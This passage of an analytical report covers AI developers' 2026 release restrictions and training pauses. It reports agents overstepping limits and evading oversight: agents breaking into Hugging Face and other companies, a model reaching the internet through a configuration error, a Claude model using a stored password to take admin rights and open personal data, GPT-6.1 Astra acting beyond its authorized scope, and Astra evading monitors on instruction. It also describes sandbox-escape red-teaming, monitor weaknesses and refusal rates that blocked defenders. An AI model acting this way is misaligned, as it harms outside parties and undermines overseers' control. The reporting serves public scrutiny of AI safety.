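Tech Trenches quotes an October post on X in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic lost time by restricting the release, but probably less than four months.

According to Anthropic's system card, staff got the first early version on 24 February. Developers still have to finish training and testing a model after employees first try it, and arrange the computing to run it for customers, so some of the six weeks before the April announcement would have passed anyway. The restriction more clearly accounts for the nine weeks or so between the announcement and Fable 5. But some observers suspected that Anthropic was short of the computing it needed to offer such an expensive model to everyone. If they were right, caution accounts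 for less of the delay than the dates suggest.

How much of its lead Anthropic lost depends on when a rival first had a comparable model, and the companies' published tests don't establish that. OpenAI's Astra, which reached paying customers in early September, is a reasonable candidate for the first such rival model. If it was, Anthropic could have had the market to itself for five months by selling Mythos to everyone in April. Instead it had three months, minus the weeks when the government took its models offline. Losing two months out of five fits Amodei's description fairly well.

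The loss is hard to see in Anthropic's accounts, though. In the second quarter, when it was withholding Mythos from most customers, its revenue was more than 70% higher than OpenAI's. It presumably gave up some growth, and AInauten reports that it had been counting on Mythos to raise revenue before its stock market listing. But Anthropic could wait partly because its older models were selling well. It also kept using Mythos for its own work, so the restriction delayed sales more than it delayed the next model.

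Tech Trenches dismissed Amodei's statement as a defensive post written months after the fact, and contrasted it with the publicity Anthropic later sought for a delay of only six weeks. The blog's main complaint is that Anthropic issues warnings when it has something to sell. These two criticisms don't fit together very well, because a company that wanted above all to advertise its sacrifices would probably not have waited until October to mention the more expensive one.

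### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

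In one expert test, Astra built a series of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a file. In another, it combined several unknown flaws in an operating system to give an account with no special rights full control. It also used two zero-days during a test meant to involve only known flaws.

OpenAI spent several weeks strengthening its safeguards before the launch. It tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still did not refuse every request, OpenAI added separate filters that check conversations, and made the model stricter with accounts the company considers risky.

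OpenAI then divided access by what customers wanted to do:

- *Paying customers* can use Astra to review code for flaws and repair them, but it refuses to create exploits, even to demonstrate a flaw, as Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports.
- *A small group of testers* got Astra's advanced cyber capabilities first.
- *Daybreak Blue*, the broader of two levels in OpenAI's program for vetted defenders, was to come next. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends it for most defenders, for work such as finding flaws and analyzing malicious software.
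- *Daybreak Red* offers models trained specially for security work, including testing exploits. In November OpenAI gave some of its members GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical.

OpenAI admitted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. It also conceded that limiting Astra would stop some businesses and public agencies from fixing weaknesses (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

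OpenAI restricted Astra as a whole only briefly. On 3 September it opened the model to a limited set of Daybreak organizations and promised it to other paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Subscribers to the expensive Pro plan were furious that corporate security customers got it first. Altman apologized for the "messy rollout", and Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout* reports that, as compensation, paying users would receive one "banked reset", apparently a fresh usage allowance, for each day without Astra. On 5 September OpenAI opened the model to its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, according to 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* notes that people on the free and cheapest plans were still excluded.

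Two days is far too short for defenders to repair much software, so Astra's safety in public use depends on its refusals and filters, and hardly at all on the order in which customers got access. The customers' reaction also shows how quickly commercial pressure builds once a company has announced a model. Within a day of the launch, OpenAI was compensating people for a wait it had told them to expect.

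### Gemini 4 Argon's two-week restriction

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially offered it through its Fairwind program, whose members include governments and trusted partners. Google vetted each organization, limited access to approved teams, and banned members from reselling or sharing it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google gave no date for a public release but said that paying software developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get access next.

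On 13 October, Google released Argon more widely to developers, businesses, scientists, and consumers who subscribed to its AI Pro or Ultra plans (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Free users still couldn't use it, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

Google spent those 13 days testing the model further, and could have extended the restriction if it had found a serious problem. But developers also launch in stages for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of computing capacity. Google had planned from the beginning to serve its highest-paying customers next, as a company would with or without a safety concern.

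Google had reason to hurry because customers comparing Argon with Astra couldn't choose Argon while access was restricted. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reported that by mid-October Argon matched Astra on a general index of AI ability, at 60% of the cost per task. Google was selling Argon at an introductory price that would double after 30 November.

### How long a head start can last

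A restricted release gives defenders a head start and lets the developer keep some customers and income while it works on safeguards. It stops being useful once attackers can get the same capability elsewhere, such as from a less careful company or an open model, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can remove that training, and the developer can't recall copies they have already downloaded.

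The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The three restrictions can be compared with that gap:

| Model | First outside access | Wider paid access | Length | Share of a 4-to-7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April | early June | about 9 weeks | 30% to 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 5 September | 2 days | 1% to 2% |
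| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 days | 6% to 11% |

If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, counting from its announcement, an open model would match it sometime between early August and early November 2026. This is only a rough estimate, because a single model can be unusually far ahead. Restricting a model may also lengthen the lag, because some developers train their models on the answers of better ones and can't easily do so with a model they aren't allowed to use.

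Even if defenders find every flaw immediately, they need much of this time to fix the software and install updates. Suppose a Glasswing partner discovers a flaw in a hospital records system after one month. The software's maker takes two months to check and fix it, and hospitals take three more to install the update, so the head start must last at least six months. If an open model that can find the flaw arrives after four, attackers have two months in which many hospitals are still exposed. Publishing the fix can make those months more dangerous, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed.

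A developer could therefore do more good by helping hospitals install updates than by extending the restriction for a few weeks. Anthropic said in June that it was shifting its support toward fixing flaws. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It reported 304 critical findings to the maintainers with proposed fixes, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The work cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). A criminal gang with an equally capable model could afford that price, which is less than $1,300 per exploit.

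Rival companies may catch up sooner than open models do. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI declared Astra Critical three months later. OpenAI did add safeguards, but defenders had less time than Anthropic had expected.

### Who gets access, and who decides

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members, and several of them, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, are also its investors. There is a good defense of the list, since a flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud can affect hundreds of millions of people, and only the companies that maintain such systems can fix them. But Anthropic acknowledged that the first group underrepresented power, water, healthcare and communications. Organizations in those industries waited eight weeks longer for a tool that could have found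 flaws in their systems.

Even after the June expansion, only about 200 organizations had access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the best cyber tools, so it had reached at most about one in a thousand of them. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program is unlikely to have a contract with Anthropic and may not pass a security review designed for companies.

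Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many vetted defenders were getting frequent refusals from the leading models. On one test of breaking into systems remotely, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra refused every one, even with Daybreak Blue access. Some researchers told TechCrunch that limits like these leave them worse off than attackers who use open models without guardrails. They have a point if the open models are nearly as good, but if Astra is still months ahead, a defender with a limited version of it may be better equipped than an attacker with an unlimited older model. OpenAI has since offered defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits, which help with the cost of access but don't reduce refusals.

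Developers also benefit from calling a model too dangerous to sell, because the claim is persuasive advertising. Tech Trenches lists Anthropic's warnings beside its launches and fundraising, though its author admits that he can't prove anyone timed them. Companies like Anthropic launch products and raise money so often that almost any warning would fall near a launch or a funding round. The flaws that Glasswing's partners found are better evidence that the danger was real. A sincere restriction can still be good marketing, which offsets some of the cost of lost sales.

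A restriction also works only if the developer can enforce it. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorized group got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The policy is still useful despite one intrusion, because finding and cutting off one group is much easier than policing millions of accounts. But each new partner gives attackers another company to break into, so Anthropic takes on more risk when it adds partners to make access fairer.

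None of these restrictions applied to the developers. Anthropic's staff had Mythos six weeks before the company announced it. They got access on the same day that Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its RSP and published its first Risk Report, which led critics to ask whether the report should have covered Mythos. Anthropic may not have known that day whether the model posed enough extra risk to belong in the report, but outsiders couldn't have raised the question then because they didn't know Mythos existed.

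A model can be dangerous in internal use, a risk that vetting customers can't address. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test with the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that a model must now pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. OpenAI also monitors what its models do and the reasoning they write down as they work. But the overview reports that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to, and that it is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning. OpenAI later shelved Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given.

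## OpenAI's training pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, July to December 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has criticized OpenAI's restructuring, the agents took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

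OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its training and testing in the summer and again in September, and then by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It did this while losing more than $10 billion a quarter and preparing to list its shares.

### What stopped, and for how long

Most of the stops concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. Agents practice using code and other tools at this stage, sometimes before they have finished their safety training, so the developer relies heavily on sandboxes, closed-off computing environments that limit what a model can reach. OpenAI also stopped some inference, which means running an existing model.

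| When | What OpenAI stopped | What continued | What happened before work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, straight after the attack | Inference in research clusters by frontier models that could run code or use the internet | Work without those tools | OpenAI checked each workload separately and changed some of them |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Some other research, and products | OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, attacked them itself and extended its monitoring |
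| Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and tests | New safety and security requirements took effect |
| 20 September to 1 October | RL training, evaluation and internal inference with its most capable models | Sales of released models | Agents tested the sandboxes, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and cut off the internet |

The details of the summer pauses come from OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September. For the later pause, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

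The pauses were partial. In *Pacing our model development*, an August issue of its policy newsletter, OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Outsiders also tended to hear about developments late. On 18 August the company described the two-week pause in the past tense, so it was apparently already over. It announced the October restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

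OpenAI presented all of these decisions as its own, and nobody outside the company had to approve a restart. It told the White House when it slowed work on Astra in early August, but an official there said it had done so voluntarily. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, may oversee them. Neither of the posts about the summer stops mentions the board committee.

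The Not For Private Gain campaign thinks the nonprofit is still accountable for the decisions, including how quickly OpenAI resumed training and testing the same models after fixing only part of the problem. When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general obtained commitments from it about such safety decisions. If the campaign is right, the attorneys general could ask what the committee knew before each restart, which the public cannot find out.

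### The slowdown of Astra in August

OpenAI had a separate reason to slow work on Astra. On 7 August it said the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well as at release. According to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI may be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

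A written rule led OpenAI to slow work on Astra, a valuable model, before it had hurt anyone. The slowdown was based on a possibility that OpenAI took more than three weeks to confirm. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

The two-week RL pause had much less basis in the framework. Below the Critical level, the framework required safeguards only before a release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing. OpenAI had been monitoring the internal work it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI later said that the pause carried out a broader commitment to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Under that commitment, OpenAI decides when a risk is unacceptable, and in July its judgment changed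 only after an attack on another company.

Altman told the newsletter writer Alex Heath that some unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they behaved in ways their developers had not intended. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," he said, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But he said OpenAI still expected to release models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run. The stricter safeguards had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but the RL pause probably affected mostly models that customers hadn't yet heard of.

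Anthropic, by contrast, said that month that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The count doesn't measure how serious each action was, and OpenAI's agents had by then attacked a real company. Still, the two developers drew different conclusions about whether to pause from similar evidence about their models.

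### The September escape and the second pause

In September, despite the August repairs, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and on 20 September began the wider pause, which it had disclosed by the 25th. Around the same time, the public learned that OpenAI agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks and had found software developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*.

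A month earlier, OpenAI had said that it was putting in controls so that no single failure would let a model reach the internet. The escape suggests that it had restarted some work before those controls were reliable. However, OpenAI had said in August that it had only started to introduce them, and finding every configuration error in a large computing network is difficult. The second pause led to a stricter rule, under which OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this an "offline world".

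Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its agents try to break out. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet, and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. Some of the flaws they exploited were in widely used software, so OpenAI reported those to the software's maintainers and then repaired its own systems.

OpenAI concluded, according to The Tribune, that its agents had no trivially easy way to get online without the monitors detecting it. That is a fairly low standard. The sandboxes could meet it even if an agent could escape undetected with some effort, or escape easily but be detected. In the second case, the monitors would have to detect the escape in time, and people would have to stop the agent. OpenAI also ran the test with the strongest models it had in September, but the sandboxes were meant for later, more capable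 models, which might find routes that the earlier ones missed. OpenAI has said it repeats such tests continuously, which helps with this problem.

Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research (which studies how to control untrustworthy AI), reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The groups published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

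### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope, the set of actions that a user or developer has permitted. For example, an agent with permission to repair one program might finish the repair by changing another team's database without permission, because this is easier.

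Saachi Jain, who now holds Heidecke's old job as head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. The two can be the same trait, because a persistent agent tries another route when the first one fails, which is useful if the obstacle is a bug and dangerous if it is a security restriction. Customers would probably have noticed the persistence first and liked it.

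OpenAI had ways to measure this before it released the original Astra. In one test, agents faced the hardest hacking tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and could cheat by attacking the security systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this 56% of the time, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected an action the agent tried to take, and OpenAI checked whether the agent stopped, looked for a safer way, tried again or got around the reviewer. Astra never got around the reviewer.

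Based on results like these, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far on 1 September. Four weeks later, the planned upgrade had failed on alignment, so good behavior in one model evidently doesn't carry over to the next without further work. The tests were simulations, and a model may behave differently in real work, but this uncertainty is a reason to take a bad result seriously.

OpenAI had launched the flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025 even though its testers felt something was off, but this time its researchers' concerns stopped a release. The researchers had better evidence, since they could point to specific failures rather than an impression. OpenAI had also promised after the 2025 episode to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch. And it had much more to lose, because another escape by a new model in October would have followed two pauses and a run of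 bad publicity. OpenAI confirmed its decision one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington.

### GPT-6.1 Sol as a substitute

OpenAI still had other models to sell. Gulf News reported that in the same week it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model, at about a fifth of the price. OpenAI also kept selling the original Astra.

Sol could only partly replace the missing upgrade. If a company had planned to spend $100,000 a month on GPT-6.1 Astra, priced like the original, and bought the same amount of work from Sol instead, OpenAI would receive $20,000. The company would need to use Sol five times as much for OpenAI to receive the full $100,000. Some customers do use more when the price falls. Sol also costs OpenAI less to run, so OpenAI may lose less profit than revenue.

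The original Astra was probably a more important substitute than Sol. Customers already paying for it could keep using it, so OpenAI would lose only the extra sales an upgrade might have brought. Astra was less than a month old and selling well when OpenAI decided to hold back its successor. Sol then gave the company a new release to promote and a cheaper product for its price war with Anthropic. Together, the two models made holding back GPT-6.1 Astra much less costly for OpenAI than it would have been for a developer with one aging model.

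Shelving a model doesn't necessarily waste the money spent on it. Unauthorized behavior often comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining has produced a base model. A developer that keeps the base model, the most expensive part, can repeat the later training with better rewards and sell the result under another name. It still loses time and part of the computing cost.

OpenAI's revenue supports the view that it could afford to wait, at least in September. Revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, even though the third quarter included the summer stops and most of the September pause. Customers pay for finished models, so a pause in training reduces sales only later, when the next model arrives late or disappoints.

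Sales later stalled, leaving a shortfall of about $12 billion a year that insiders blamed largely on GPT-6.2. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have sold better, or whether the pauses made GPT-6.2 worse. But if the pauses and the shelving caused a tenth of the shortfall, they cost OpenAI about $100 million a month.

### New rules and more computing for safety

On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework to cover training more fully (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The 2025 version dealt mainly with release, and the July attack had happened long before that stage.

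By November OpenAI had separate stages for research on a model, use by its own employees and release to customers. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. As access widens, OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on limits built into the product.

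OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. A developer using ordinary tests can go ahead if it finds nothing alarming, but with a safety case it must explain why the danger is low. Before a large training run, the developer has to predict the behavior of a model that doesn't exist yet, so the argument must depend mostly on the sandbox and the monitors. OpenAI's own staff still judge whether the argument is good enough.

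The monitoring starts with simple detectors that check a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule calls for a pause even when staff are uncertain, whereas many decisions in OpenAI's framework depend on someone first concluding that a risk is serious.

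OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the inference being monitored. If the company can't get more chips, monitoring would take up about a sixth of the capacity assigned to that work, the equivalent of losing about 61 days a year. The two-week and 11-day pauses total 25 days, so the new monitoring could slow the affected work more over a year than both pauses combined.

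In September Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI had moved 5% to 10% of its computing power to safety. If OpenAI keeps to that figure, safety researchers will get far more computing power than it promised the Superalignment team in 2023. OpenAI pledged 20% then, but spread it over four years and based it on the much smaller amount of computing power it had at the time. As with the 2023 pledge, outsiders can't check Chen's figure. They also can't tell whether it includes the new monitoring, which OpenAI needs to run its agents at all.

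OpenAI could reverse most of these changes without breaking a law. California's law requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but a promise in a blog post may not count as part of that framework. The safety reviews and the ban on internet access would be harder to drop quietly if OpenAI wrote them into the framework's new version.

### Altman's call for limits on superintelligence

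On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to humans, and relax the limits as safety measures improve and people become more capable. They thought humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody understood what it was doing. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

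They also proposed that a developer should have to prove its safeguards are adequate each time its models pass a new capability threshold. OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight on average (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

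Perplexity is attractive as a measure because a developer can calculate it early in training, and it is hard to improve without making a better model. But the score depends on the text used and on how a model splits words into tokens, so companies would have to agree on a common test. Perplexity is also a poor measure of the kind of skill that caused trouble in 2026. RL can make an agent much more persistent, or better at hacking, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Two models with the same perplexity could pose very different dangers, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests too. It said the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor a model, because this has become harder as models have improved.

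OpenAI decided to publish its perplexity results over time, which was a real concession because rivals could learn from them. It was also one of the few steps described in the essay that didn't depend on anyone else agreeing.

The essay also says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had made a related argument on 6 September, three days after Astra's launch. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards. On the same day, OpenAI published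 a post about how much its research had sped up.

Critics found the essay hard to accept. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked that it would help if somebody could do something about the pace of AI progress, and noted that the essay appeared only hours after Anthropic announced its own delay. Altman can slow OpenAI, and had done so for 11 days, but he can't slow other developers alone. The essay is more convincing about that problem than about why OpenAI's own limits should wait for an agreement.

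### A working process, public damage or a cheap pause

OpenAI's safety process deserves the most credit for slowing Astra in August and for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. In August, OpenAI followed a rule it had set in 2025, even though the model hadn't caused an incident. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it found a fault through internal tests before customers did. OpenAI also wasn't the first to publicize the shelving, so it's less likely that the company held back the model mainly to impress people.

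The July and September pauses are better explained as reactions to failures. OpenAI's safeguards hadn't contained its agents, and outsiders were harmed. Since July it has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, so the problem was much wider than one attack. OpenAI says tests it ran afterward show that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, it already had safeguards that could have stopped the agents but chose not to use them in the test where the incident happened, and it could easily have fixed this in June.

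The public damage may also have helped the process work. Researchers who object to a launch have a stronger case when executives remember what happened the last time an agent got out. This influence could fade after a few quiet months, unlike a written requirement, which stays in force until someone changes it.

The pauses were short, and some of their costs were small relative to OpenAI's revenue. Experts told Fortune, in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), that the computing used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At its third-quarter rate of sales, OpenAI takes in $15 million in less than four hours. The experts' estimate leaves out the engineers' time, the idle training capacity and the delay to later models, which OpenAI says were expensive. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, objected in August that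 keeping people in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", and OpenAI's leaders have since said something similar.

Even a short pause can be useful. The September pause lasted 11 days and left OpenAI with an offline training system, which protects outsiders for as long as the company keeps it. Whether the developer fixes the cause before restarting matters more than how long it stops. By that standard, OpenAI restarted too early in August. The October restart looks better justified, but when OpenAI announced it, METR and Redwood had not yet checked the repairs to the weaknesses they had found.

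OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the decision that appeared to cost it the most, when the original Astra was new and revenue was rising. By December, the original Astra was no longer new and revenue had stopped rising. If OpenAI's next model fails the same tests, the company will have to hold it back without a popular new model to sell in its place.

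## Anthropic's six-week training delay and its stock market listing, August to December 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after listing its shares, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI, by contrast, had paused mostly because something had gone wrong, and Anthropic's pauses of some work that summer looked much more like OpenAI's. A company can prepare for a planned delay, but it has no emergency to point to when investors ask why it is giving up time.

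### The August pauses

In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, and in September it disclosed another case, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. It later gave investors details of tests in which four models reached outside systems during sessions of 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had left the internet connected even though its instructions required it to be off. One early model kept working on a task that had no solution, found a stored password, and used it to become an administrator on another organization's system. It then changed settings and opened an individual's personal data. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and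 security failures* (2026), which draws on Reuters.

Anthropic stopped some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces where agents practice. At the end of August it described a wider reorganization. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that product teams had stopped developing new features. Fortune (2026) reported that the transfers had begun in April, so the hacking disclosures can't have been the only reason for them. Anthropic also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

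Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work. This is a better rule than a fixed end date because a team that hasn't finished the repairs has to keep working on them. However, Anthropic presumably decided for itself when a team had met the criteria.

Anthropic finished training models despite the pauses. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models completed training, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. Anthropic's product teams had clearly resumed releases by 22 September, when the company launched Claude Opus 5.5. It is less clear when the cybersecurity tests restarted.

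### What Anthropic told investors

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month to better protect its weights and other intellectual property from theft. It warned that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a related warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

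*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus. Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" in that version and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. The company believed the market would reward safe systems but conceded that the returns were unclear. It did not say how much it spends on safety. In September it had reported that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety in one sample week in July.

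In the same version, Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Anthropic therefore depends on regular launches but has warned its shareholders that it may hold them back. That warning also made it safer for Anthropic to delay, because such warnings help protect a company from lawsuits.

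Anthropic also warned about relying on its own models to build new ones. This speeds up development, but a flawed model could pass its faults on to later models, where they would be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reports. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

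Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down further only if the whole industry did. He also thought the company was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, perhaps to sound like a normal business. Five weeks later, Anthropic publicly described that willingness at length.

### Who controls the company

Investors who dislike a delay can't do much about it at a shareholders' meeting. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes five kinds of stock:

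| Stock | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
| Class N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| Class F (a single share) | A company whose initial members are Anthropic's seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
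| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

If every outside investor wanted to replace Amodei for delaying a profitable model, they would still have at most 49.9% of the votes, so the founders could defeat them in any general vote. They could also vote on only a minority of the directors, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses the rest.

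Shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and makes its shares less attractive to the researchers it wants to hire or keep. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the listing but had promised to buy computing worth several times that amount.

The Trust could in principle insist on a delay that the founders wanted to abandon, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. He sees the Trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to overturn their board's decision in 2023, whereas Anthropic's employees would have a formal way to overrule the Trust if they sided with the founders. Many of them also own shares, so they stand to gain if the company moves fast.

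This structure protects a delay from impatient investors as long as the founders support it. If the founders decide to end the delay, outside shareholders are unlikely to object, and the Trust might not be able to stop the founders.

### The steps announced on 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The main steps were:

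- *Later pretraining.* Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.
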